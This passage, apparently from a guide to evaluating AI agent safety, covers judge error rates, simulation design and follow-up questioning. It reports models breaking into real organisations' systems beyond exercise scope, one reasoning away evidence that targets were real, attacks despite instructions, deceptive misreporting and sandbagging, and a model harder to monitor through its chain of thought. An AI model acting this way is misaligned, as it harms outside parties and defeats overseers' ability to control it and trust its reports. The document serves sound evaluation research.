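The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the whole set, so a model that wrote working code for every problem could score as low as 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

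These benchmarks measure capability, but a safety test can go wrong in the same ways. For example, a rule that requires an agent to stop a migration with one particular command would fail an agent that stopped it safely with another.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads the transcript of a run and decides whether the agent behaved safely. It can assess conduct that a simple program cannot, such as misleading a customer. It can be wrong because it misreads the transcript, or because the transcript lacks the fact that determines whether the agent behaved safely.

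*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether agents become less safe when they carry memories from earlier tasks. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge and had a human annotator check 855 pairs of responses, one without memory and one with it. The tasks included work for a medical practice and a university registrar.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses that the judge flagged | 79 of 83 | 175 of 177 |
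| Safe responses that the judge flagged | 35 of 772 | 112 of 678 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The judge missed very few unsafe responses in either condition, but it flagged safe ones far more often when the agent had a memory.

Many studies report only how often the judge and a human agree. In *DailySafe* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5.5 matched a manual check of safety in 269 of 300 runs, or 89.7%. This figure does not measure the judge's sensitivity. If 31 of the 300 runs were unsafe, a judge that passed every run would also score 89.7% but have a sensitivity of zero.

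Human labels can also be wrong. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators agreed on only 128 of 160 runs. The judge matched their shared label in 85.2% of those 128 runs, but across all 160 runs it matched individual annotators' labels in only 78.1% of comparisons. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be the annotators' errors.

Evaluators can get more reliable labels by creating the failures deliberately. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk, generated correct runs with a script and inserted one faulty step into copies of them, which gave 400 runs with exact labels. He then showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, the reply was the same as in the correct run, so the judge could not tell the two apart. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, and flagged the correct runs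 just as often.

Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the correct runs from its flag rate on the faulty copies. This difference, usually written *J*, equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for one that flags failures and safe runs equally often. When a fault changed the outcome in the support desk's records, the judge flagged 84% of the faulty runs, but *J* was only 0.39. When the fault left the outcome intact, the judge flagged 45% and *J* was 0.05.

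### Correcting the observed failure rate

To validate a proxy, the evaluator collects runs with known ground truth from a simulator, inserted faults or a later investigation. These must include both failures and safe runs, and should resemble the runs in the real test. The evaluator fixes any threshold beforehand and applies the proxy without looking at the ground truth. Sensitivity is then the proportion of failures that the proxy flags, and specificity is the proportion of safe runs that it doesn't flag.

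The evaluator can use these proportions to correct the failure rate in runs whose ground truth is unknown. Flags come from two sources, real failures that the proxy detects and safe runs that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

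Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, likewise argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, rather than just publish the miss rate alongside it.

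Suppose a proxy flags 80 of 1,000 runs and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. About 35 runs were therefore real failures, of which the proxy flagged about 32 and missed three or four. The other 48 or so flags are false alarms. An evaluator who reported the uncorrected 8% would overstate the failure rate by more than a factor of two.

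### Why rare failures are hard to measure

When failures are rare, nearly all runs are safe, so the estimate depends heavily on specificity. The table uses the same 80 flags and sensitivity of 0.90.

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate | False alarms among the 80 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.9% | 9 |
| 0.97 | 5.7% | 28 |
| 0.95 | 3.5% | 48 |
| 0.92 | 0% | 80 |

With a specificity of 0.92, a thousand safe runs would produce 80 flags. The estimate of zero therefore means only that the flags provide no evidence of failure, and the agent may still fail sometimes. With an even lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate, which means either the specificity is wrong for these runs or chance has produced unusually few flags. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80, with the specificity at 0.95, raises the estimate only from 3.5% to 4%.

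The evaluator therefore needs to know the specificity precisely, which takes many safe runs. If the proxy passes 190 of 200 safe runs, the measured specificity is 0.95, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.91 to 0.97. Over that range, the corrected failure rate goes from below zero to about 6%. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point on either side would take roughly 1,800 safe runs.

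Even if the error rates were known exactly, the number of the 1,000 runs that the proxy flags would vary by chance. That alone gives the 3.5% estimate an interval of about 1.5% to 5.5%. Dividing by *J* magnifies this uncertainty, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) emphasises. The increase is slight when *J* is 0.85, but when *J* is 0.05, as with some of Mohammadi's faults, the uncertainty grows twentyfold and the correction is useless.

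*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for programs that monitor a self-driving car's planned movements. When the researchers allowed one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the driving system. Allowing a false alarm every 30 seconds raised this to between 71% and 84%. A useful monitor might need to raise only one false alarm an hour, but the researchers could not measure a rate that low because they had only 50 minutes of driving to test on.

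If failures are much rarer than false alarms, the evaluator can use the proxy to choose runs for closer inspection. With a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the example proxy would flag about 51 runs in 1,000, and on average about one would be a real failure. A reviewer who can establish the ground truth from the flagged runs can remove the false alarms, but the missed failures remain among the runs the proxy passed. In the example with 80 flags, the other 920 runs contain only three or four failures, so a random sample of 100 of them would include a failure only about a third of the time.

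### Using error rates from another setting

Error rates measured in one condition may fail to correct a judge's results in another, as the study of agents with memory shows. The annotator labeled 9.7% of responses without memory and 20.7% of those with memory as unsafe, while the judge flagged 13.3% and 33.6%. If an evaluator had validated the judge only on responses without memory and used those error rates to correct both of the judge's figures, the results would have been 9.7% and 32.0%.

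The figure for responses without memory would be right, but the figure for responses with memory would be more than 11 percentage points too high. The correction would also make the comparison less accurate. Memory raised the unsafe share by 11 points based on the annotator's labels, by 20 based on the uncorrected judge's, and by 22 after the borrowed correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows more generally that using the same error rates for different models can bias a comparison if the judge's errors differ between them, and that the bias grows as *J* shrinks.

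An error rate is an average over different kinds of run, so it changes between settings when the mix of runs changes. The do-nothing agent's pass rate was about six times as high on the airline tasks as on the retail tasks under the same grading method, because a larger share of the airline tasks required neither a change to the database nor any particular text. A proxy's sensitivity also depends on which faults occur. If most failures in validation left obvious traces but most failures in the real test do not, the proxy will miss more of the real test's failures than the evaluator expects.

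The evaluator should therefore establish the ground truth for a new sample in each setting and for each agent. When that is impossible, as it often is on a live system, the evaluator can publish corrected rates for a range of plausible error rates. A conclusion is weak if it holds only at the most favourable end of that range.

### Training and selection on a proxy

A proxy also becomes less reliable when developers train an agent to score well on it, or pick the version with the best score. Training rewards anything that improves the score, whether or not it improves safety. For example, a driving agent that loses points whenever its time to collision falls below 4.5 seconds can learn to leave more room, but it can also learn to drive five metres behind another car at exactly the same speed. The gap is then not closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the agent loses no points.

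Training can weaken a proxy even if the agent never learns a new way to deceive it. Suppose an agent fails in 500 of 10,000 runs, and 400 of these failures leave a clear trace in the transcript. A judge that raises no false alarms flags 95% of the clear failures and 10% of the obscure ones, 390 in total, so its sensitivity is 78%. The developer then trains the agent to avoid flags, which removes 90% of the clear failures and none of the obscure ones.

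| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failures | 400 | 40 |
| Obscure failures | 100 | 100 |
| Failures that the judge flags | 390 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 34% |

The agent is safer, but by less than the judge's flags suggest. An evaluator who still assumed a sensitivity of 78% would estimate 62 failures when there were 140. Selection has a similar effect. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may have fewer failures, or just more of the kind the judge overlooks.

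SWE-bench Verified shows how training can inflate a score. Its problems and solutions are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. A model could therefore pass by reproducing an answer from its training data. Exposure to the answers is a different problem from training against a grader, but both can raise the score without improving the ability it is supposed to measure.

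To limit the effect, evaluators can keep the scenarios private and use at least one proxy that is not used in training or in choosing which version to release. They should also remeasure the error rates after each round of training, on runs by the new version. Inserted faults are less useful here because they reproduce failures the evaluator already knows about.

### Combining proxies

Two proxies can make up for each other's errors if those errors are independent. The table gives the expected numbers when each proxy has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 35 of 1,000 runs are failures.

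| Rule | Failures flagged, out of 35 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one proxy | 32 | 48 |
| Flag a run if either proxy flags it | 35 | 94 |
| Flag a run only if both proxies flag it | 28 | 2 |

A rule that flags a run when either proxy indicates failure catches almost every failure but doubles the false alarms. Requiring both proxies to indicate failure nearly eliminates the false alarms but misses more failures. The better rule depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, and on whether anyone will check the flagged runs.

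Real proxies often make the same mistakes. Suppose two proxies each miss 10% of failures, and 8% of all failures are missed by both. Flagging a run when either proxy flags it then gives a sensitivity of 92%, instead of the 99% expected if their errors were independent. Errors are clearly dependent when an evaluator asks one judge several times. *Catching One in Five* cites a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude caught few of the errors in other models' answers, and taking several opinions from the same model did not help. An evaluator can detect shared errors by counting how many failures both proxies miss on runs with known ground truth.

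Proxies are more likely to fail separately if they rely on different evidence. For road intersections, *PRISA* (2026) pairs time to collision, which suits one car following another, with a forecast of how soon one road user will reach a spot that another has just left, which suits crossing paths. Each covers conflicts that the other handles badly. Nakamura and colleagues found that most of the reactor strategies they reviewed similarly combine thermocouples with other instruments, usually water-level sensors. They consider this more reliable because the instruments' weaknesses do not usually coincide in the same accident. But they add that combining instruments would not solve every problem and that engineers should still validate the combination for each foreseeable accident.

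Combining proxies cannot recover a fact that is missing from all the evidence. The evaluator then needs a new source, such as a fuller log, another instrument or perhaps a signal from inside the model.

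## Building a simulation in which the hidden state is known

A simulation can provide the missing fact because the evaluator creates the hidden state rather than inferring it. The agent gets readings from simulated instruments and has no more information than it would in a real plant or database. The grader reads the true state from the program's variables. In the earlier notation, the grader has the complete history *h* and can calculate *F*(*h*) directly.

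If the program saves its starting state and random numbers, the evaluator can also replay the same fault with one action delayed or left out, which a live system never allows. But every verdict is about the simulated system, so its value depends on how the evaluator builds the simulation.

### What the agent reads and what the grader reads

The first step is to list the simulation's variables and decide which ones the agent may read. For the data migration, the list might look like this.

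| Variable | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|
| Number of records moved | Yes |
| Mismatches in each sample of 200 | Yes |
| Any single record in either database | Yes, but each comparison takes simulated time |
| Whether the conversion program has the bug | No |
| Number of corrupted records | No |
| Whether the run has passed or failed | No |

Comparisons have to take time because nothing else keeps the corruption hidden. If they were instant, the agent could check everything before the next batch, and the test would no longer have a hidden state.

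The evaluator then writes rules for how actions and the passage of time change the hidden variables. If the bug is present, it corrupts 3% of the records in each new batch. Staff edit a few records in the old database, and after the switch they make all edits in the new one.

A simulation with a rule such as "stopping the migration saves the data" assumes in advance which action is right. The cockpit simulator in *AeroCopilotBench* has this weakness because its responses come from the same handbooks as its grading rules. A better simulation keeps two small, real databases, applies every action to them and lets the grader count the policies that still have a correct copy. If the evaluator adds a failing disk under the old database, stopping the migration can be the wrong action.

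The agent needs feedback from the simulated system but should get none from the grader. A file named "corrupt_scenario_07" would reveal the fault, and so would a repair tool that exists only in faulty scenarios. Agents can infer a lot from such traces. In work published in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed an agent in a sandbox, or isolated test environment. AISI reported that, despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

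The grader should therefore run on a separate machine. The evaluator can also check for leaks by collecting everything the agent could read before the first cue and using a program to predict from it whether the fault is present. If the program beats chance on scenarios that were not used to build it, the agent could do the same.

### Scripts that must fail and scripts that must pass

Before testing any agent, the evaluator should run two scripts on each faulty scenario. The first, a do-nothing solver, must fail. If it passes, the fault is harmless, the run ends too early or the grader is not checking the right thing. In τ-bench, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. The second script, a reference solver, carries out the correct response and must pass. If it fails, the scenario may be impossible or the grader may be rejecting correct responses.

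The reference solver should use only what the agent can read. A script that stops the migration because it can see the bug variable shows that the stop command works and that there is time to use it, but not that the agent could have known to stop. Running both versions tests these separately. If the first passes and the script limited to the agent's instruments fails, the scenario can be passed but gives the agent no adequate cue. This would happen in about 17% of runs with the rarer bug described earlier, which changes only 0.1% of records.

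If every conversion program in the test had the bug, an agent that stopped every migration would do well. The test therefore also needs healthy migrations, where an unnecessary stop counts as a failure. The scripts should then give these results.

| Script | Bug present | No bug |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops the migration | Must fail | Must pass |
| Stops during the first batch | Passes | Must fail |
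| Stops after three mismatches in one sample | Must pass | Must pass |

Trying the third script could expose a flaw in the migration example. Suppose staff edits cause an average of one harmless mismatch per sample, with the number varying by chance. About 8% of healthy samples would contain three or more, so over 100 batches the script would stop almost every healthy migration, as would an agent that followed the rule exactly. If harmless mismatches averaged 0.1 per sample, the script would stop only about 1.5% of healthy migrations.

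If staff edits are common at the real company, the evaluator should keep them common in the simulation and instead have the agent draw a second sample of 2,000 records before it stops the job. Staff edits would produce about 10 mismatches in that sample and the bug would add about 60, so a threshold of 30 mismatches would almost always distinguish edits alone from edits plus the bug.

### Recording attempts as well as actions

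A grader who checks only the state of the databases would miss an agent that tried to delete the old database and was refused permission. The grader needs a log of attempts to see that the permission system protected the data, not the agent.

Park, McComb and colleagues built a prototype of such a log for a simulated nuclear plant, described in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (2026, PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment). A language model receives the plant's current state and its place in a written procedure, then proposes an action, such as adjusting a valve or moving to the next step. A validation program checks the proposal, and the simulator carries it out only if it passes.

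Each log entry records the time, the procedure step, the proposed action, the result of the check and the state of the plant beforehand. If the action was accepted, the entry also records the state afterwards. If it was rejected, the entry records the reason. The demonstration consists of two accepted actions and four that the researchers intended the program to reject. It shows that the log works, but Park and colleagues make no claim about how well the model would run a plant.

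Two of the rejected actions show why an evaluator cannot just count rejections. One set a feedwater valve to 1.5 when the permitted range was 0 to 1, which is probably a slip. Another tried to shut down the reactor at a step that did not call for it, which could be a costly mistake or the right response to something the procedure had overlooked. The evaluator should decide beforehand which attempts count as failures. If the agent will have the same validation program in deployment, the evaluator should report the rate of dangerous attempts, which describes the agent alone, separately from the rate at which they succeed, which describes the agent together with its safeguards.

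The prototype limits the model to 25 kinds of action. This makes the log easy to read, but it prevents researchers from seeing what else the model would have tried. The log also stores the model's stated reason for each action. Park and colleagues treat these reasons as supplementary and base their analysis on the actions and the changes in the plant, because a stated reason may not reflect how the model made its choice.

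### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated plant to test how language-model agents cope with hostile messages. Five agents, all using the same model, share a nuclear control room. One commands, two operate the reactor and turbine sides, one does minor field work and one gives independent safety advice. An automated adversary sends messages for up to ten turns, and the agents can act on them or not.

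At every step, the program computes whether each of six critical safety functions is intact, degraded or lost. The run fails and ends as soon as any function is lost. No language model judges the outcome. The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models.

| Model | Sessions that ended in a lost function | Share | Sessions that only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
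| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |

In fifty sessions, at least one model failed, but all four never failed in the same session. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses, so a panel of different models might be safer than any one of them.

The counts give only weak support for this. If the four models had failed independently at these rates, at least one model would have failed in about 55 sessions, and the expected number of sessions in which all four failed would have been 0.02. The observed failures overlap slightly more than that. Each model ran each session only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Repeating the sessions would show whether each model fails in the same ones every time.

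The failure rates depend heavily on the sessions. In a larger experiment, the adversary wrote new messages for each model, and GPT-5.4 mini lost a function in 23.7% of its 574 sessions, compared with 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models are in the opposite order in the table, but the gap there is small enough to be chance, unlike the gap in the larger experiment. Lee and colleagues warn that replaying fixed messages does not measure how a model would fare against an adversary that adapts to it.

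Safeguards also changed the failure rates. In the larger experiment, switching on all ten optional safeguards lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. An evaluator therefore has to report which safeguards were active along with any failure rate.

#### The limit and the plant model

Failing a run only when a function is lost is more lenient than the NRC's preferred limit, which also covers a severe challenge to a function. But a rule that also counted degradation might fail a team that was responding correctly. In one of the accident scenarios, a small coolant leak degrades a function about 50 steps after the leak starts.

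The lenient rule also has a weakness. A run can end because the recorded messages run out, and the team then passes even if a function is degraded and getting worse. The evaluator could let the simulation continue without new messages until the function recovers or is lost. The log records every degraded function, so readers could also recount the failures under a stricter rule.

The simulation hides less of the plant's state than a real control room does. The program calculates an overall plant mode and shows it to the agents. The mode is "normal" only if all six functions are intact and none of the most serious alarms is active, so agents that see "normal" know that no function has begun to degrade. The crew at Three Mile Island had no such indicator. An evaluator who wanted to test diagnosis would have to remove the mode from the agents' screens or calculate it only from the instrument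 readings.

The plant consists of 14 variables, such as coolant flow and pressurizer level, updated by fixed rules. Lee and colleagues describe it as an abstract text simulator and say their results concern how a team of agents holds up under hostile pressure, not how a reactor behaves. The rates of 8.7% to 12.1% are therefore evidence about the agents' decisions in this setting and cannot be used to estimate how often they would endanger a real plant.

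### How faithful the simulation must be

Simulators for licensing human operators have to meet a much higher standard. Under the American standard ANSI/ANS-3.5, each simulator is judged against the plant whose control room it copies. In a simulated accident, readings must change in the direction engineers expect and must not violate physical laws. The simulator must also produce only the alarms and automatic actions the real plant would produce in the same conditions, and it must produce all of them. A missing alarm would make a scenario unfairly hard, and an extra one could reveal the answer.

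The United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving systems include an assessment of whether a simulation is credible for a particular use. The assessment covers what the simulation can represent, how well its results match measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The guidelines combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of vehicles in service.

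Both documents assume that there is a real system to compare the simulation with, and evaluators of software agents often have one. For example, an evaluator could replay past incidents from the insurance company's logs in the simulation and check that it produces the same alerts at about the same times.

A simulation can reveal only the hidden states its designers modelled, even if it matches the real system on every past incident. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the simulator used to train the operators could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. Testing crews on it therefore could not have shown how they would respond to that combination.

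The evaluator can vary the doubtful simplifications to see which ones change the verdict. In the simulated migration, the bug corrupts records at random. The real bug might affect only one type of policy, and all the policies of that type might be in the last batch. The first 99 batches would then contain no corrupted records, and staff would switch to the new database as soon as the last batch finished. An agent that passes every version with random corruption would fail this one, and so would the reference solver.

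AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, show how omissions affect what a result means. The models had to take administrative control of part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An unrelated fault cut short one GPT-6 Astra run, which AISI did not count as a failure.

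According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, no real users and no cloud services. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The successes therefore do not show that the models could successfully attack a company whose staff were watching for intrusions.

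A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The successes therefore show only what the models can do from inside the network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is stronger evidence because it failed despite the easier start. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

### When the agent cannot tell simulation from reality

An agent in a realistic simulation may be unable to tell for certain that it is in one. This usually helps the evaluator, who wants the agent to behave as it would in deployment. The uncertainty becomes dangerous if the agent believes it is in a simulation but can reach the outside world.

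Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such a case. An outside partner had built exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

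The hidden state here was whether a target was real, and at first neither the agent nor the evaluator knew it. Anthropic found out only by reviewing the records of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The three models involved behaved differently as evidence accumulated:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. It obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
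- Claude Mythos 5 considered that its actions might affect the real internet, but reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation. Its harmful software ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model decided that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

A later scan by Anthropic found four incidents in total, all in exercises built by the same partner. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often models stop, because Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access, and a model that noticed an open connection and immediately left it alone would not be among them.

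In AISI's case, the open connection was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve one of two simulated networks. AISI had given the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

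According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think that the task had no solution within its limits. This mistake does not fully explain why agents went outside the exercise, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

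The live connection also meant the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts online, and later agents found and used them. An evaluator can avoid this with a closed simulation by starting every run from a fresh copy of it.

### Out-of-scope actions in a simulated internet

AISI then built an environment with a simulated internet for a test it published on 28 September. In this environment, an agent could go beyond its task without affecting anyone. The evaluators know which simulated systems are outside the exercise, so they no longer have to investigate to establish the ground truth.

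Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. As before, the filters against misuse were off.

AISI also rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on the simulated internet, according to Help Net Security. Unclear instructions may have contributed to the 29.2%, but they cannot explain the attacks after the rewrite.

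Some of GPT-6 Astra's higher rate may come from an automatic reply that the other two models never received. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and the reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The other two models never asked. An evaluator can remove this doubt by having the system clearly refuse such requests, so that an agent that still goes ahead has plainly exceeded its authority.

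AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. An agent might behave better because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it believes that nobody can be hurt. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would do this on the real internet. In AISI's live-internet runs in July, however, two other models took out-of-scope actions when the targets were real.

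### Defining "out of scope" as a failure

The six runs that Anthropic reported get different verdicts under different failure rules.

| Failure rule | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access to a system outside the exercise | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The agent continues after concluding that the system is real | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The agent continues after strong evidence that the system is real | Fails | Probably fails | Depends on when the evidence became strong |

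The first rule is right for counting incidents, because the organisations were affected whatever the model believed. It is an unfair test of the agent, which was told that it could not reach real systems and had no cue to stop until evidence to the contrary appeared.

The second rule depends on the agent's beliefs, which are hidden too. It also rewards an agent for explaining away the evidence, as Mythos 5 did. The third rule avoids this by judging the agent on the evidence it received. To apply it consistently, the evaluator must list in advance what counts as strong evidence, such as a working account with an outside company or data about real customers.

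A better-designed test would list the systems in scope and tell the agent to stop and report if it reaches anything else. The agent would not need to work out what is real, because an unlisted address would be out of scope whether it belonged to a simulated company or a real one. AISI already gives each of its cyber tasks a defined scope and rules about what counts as an intended solution. Its live-internet runs in July suggest that these rules also need to cover how the agent uses permitted resources. For example, a grader could check the log against the rule "You may use the internet only to download tools from these three sites."

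No list can cover every harmful act, and an agent should not need to be told not to deceive strangers. The evaluator can add a short list of acts that count as failures even if the instructions don't mention them, such as contacting people outside the exercise or publishing harmful code. The evaluator should count these failures separately from breaches of the stated scope, because a high rate of them suggests that the agent cannot work safely with incomplete instructions, while a high rate of scope breaches suggests that it disregards the instructions it has.

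Network controls outside the agent must also enforce the boundary by blocking everything not on the list. The evaluator can test these controls with a third script that tries to reach a harmless outside address from the agent's machine. The attempt must fail. Running this script before each series of tests could have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises before any model found it.

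## Judging failure when the hidden state is inside the agent

Even when a log shows that an agent contacted a system outside the exercise, evaluators need other evidence to establish that the agent did so knowingly, because that depends on how the agent interpreted its instructions.

### Failure rules that need a belief or an aim

Evaluators can apply many failure rules without knowing the agent's internal state. If a rule forbids deleting the only backup, an agent that deletes it has failed, whatever its reasons. But evaluators cannot judge from behaviour alone whether an agent has broken a rule that contains a word such as "knowingly", "deceive" or "deliberately".

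| Rule | What the evaluator must know about the agent |
|---|---|
| Do not delete the only backup | Nothing |
| Do not knowingly break an instruction | It believed that the instruction applied and forbade the action |
| Do not deceive the user | It believed its statement was false and aimed to make the user accept it |
| Do not deliberately underperform on a test (sandbagging) | It could have done better and aimed for a lower result |

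For judging failure, a belief is whatever the agent consistently treats as true in its answers and actions, and an aim is an outcome it consistently acts to bring about. The evaluator can use these definitions without settling whether a model has a mind.

Suppose that in the data migration, the sample from batch 37 contains four mismatches, so the agent should stop. Instead it writes "Batch 37 passed the check" and starts batch 38. There are at least three possible explanations:

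- **Error:** the agent overlooked some of the mismatches in a long table.
- **Misunderstanding:** it counted four, but took the limit of three to mean 3% of the sample, which would be six records.
- **Intent:** it knew that the batch had failed and reported a pass so that it could finish the job.

The log could be the same in all three cases. All three runs fail under a rule that the agent must stop at three mismatches, but only the last fails under a rule against deception. What the developer should do also depends on the explanation. A clearer table might prevent the error, and a clearer instruction might prevent the misunderstanding, but neither would help with an agent that misreports results to finish a job. That agent might also misreport other things.

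### Follow-up questions in operator examinations

Nuclear examiners have the same difficulty with people. The NRC rejects "understanding" and "observing" as standards for a critical task, so examiners have to rely on actions they can verify.

Examiners ask about an applicant's thinking afterwards, but under the NRC rules a follow-up question must relate to something the applicant did, said or failed to do in the test. They can use it to clarify an action, to find the main cause of an error, or to decide whether an unexpected action was an error. Where possible, they wait until the simulator is frozen, and they write down both the question and the answer.

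The order of the questions matters too. When examiners test a senior operator applicant's knowledge of the plant's technical specifications, they first ask what each event meant for those specifications, without hinting at which events are important. They ask more detailed questions only if they find a deficiency.

The answers can therefore affect the grade, but the applicant must still meet the standard for each critical task. An applicant who never isolated the ruptured generator cannot pass that task by explaining afterwards why isolation matters. The explanation helps the examiner decide which competency to mark down. If a colleague corrects an applicant's mistake, the examiner still grades the applicant as if nobody had corrected it.

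An agent evaluator can use the same arrangement, and questions about the task work well for agents because the answers can be checked. For example, the evaluator could ask the agent how many mismatches require a stop. If it answers "three records" every time, it probably did not misunderstand the limit. Unlike an examiner questioning a person, the evaluator can also save the run at the moment of the false report and put each question to a separate copy of the agent, so that one question cannot influence the answer to another.

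Asking an agent about its motive is less informative than asking a human operator. An operator may misremember or lie, but has a memory of the event. An agent asked why it reported a pass generates its answer from the text it has at that point. If the system has discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, the agent may have no better evidence about its motive than anyone else who reads the log. The evaluator still has to test the agent's explanation as a hypothesis.

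### Establishing a belief before testing honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separates lying from being wrong. The researchers first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it believes about a fact. They then put the model under pressure to say something else, for example by having it write publicity for a company with something to hide. A statement that contradicts the model's earlier answers counts as a lie. A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

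To judge the false report on batch 37, an evaluator could copy the run just before the agent writes it and ask the copies whether the batch passed. If they consistently answer that it failed, the report contradicts what the agent appears to believe.

This method assumes the agent answers the neutral question honestly, but an agent with a reason to mislead the user may have the same reason to mislead the questioner. The question may also make a copy recount the mismatches and notice some that the original overlooked, in which case the evaluator would mistake an error for a lie. To check for this, the evaluator can let some copies continue without the question and see how many correct the report by themselves.

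### The written chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it can answer questions that can't be answered from the actions alone. In the cockpit fire described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery armed because it treated this as normal, so its mistake was misunderstanding the procedure.

But a chain of thought may leave out what caused the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, which showed that the hint had influenced the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

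Newer models can be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of chain-of-thought control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

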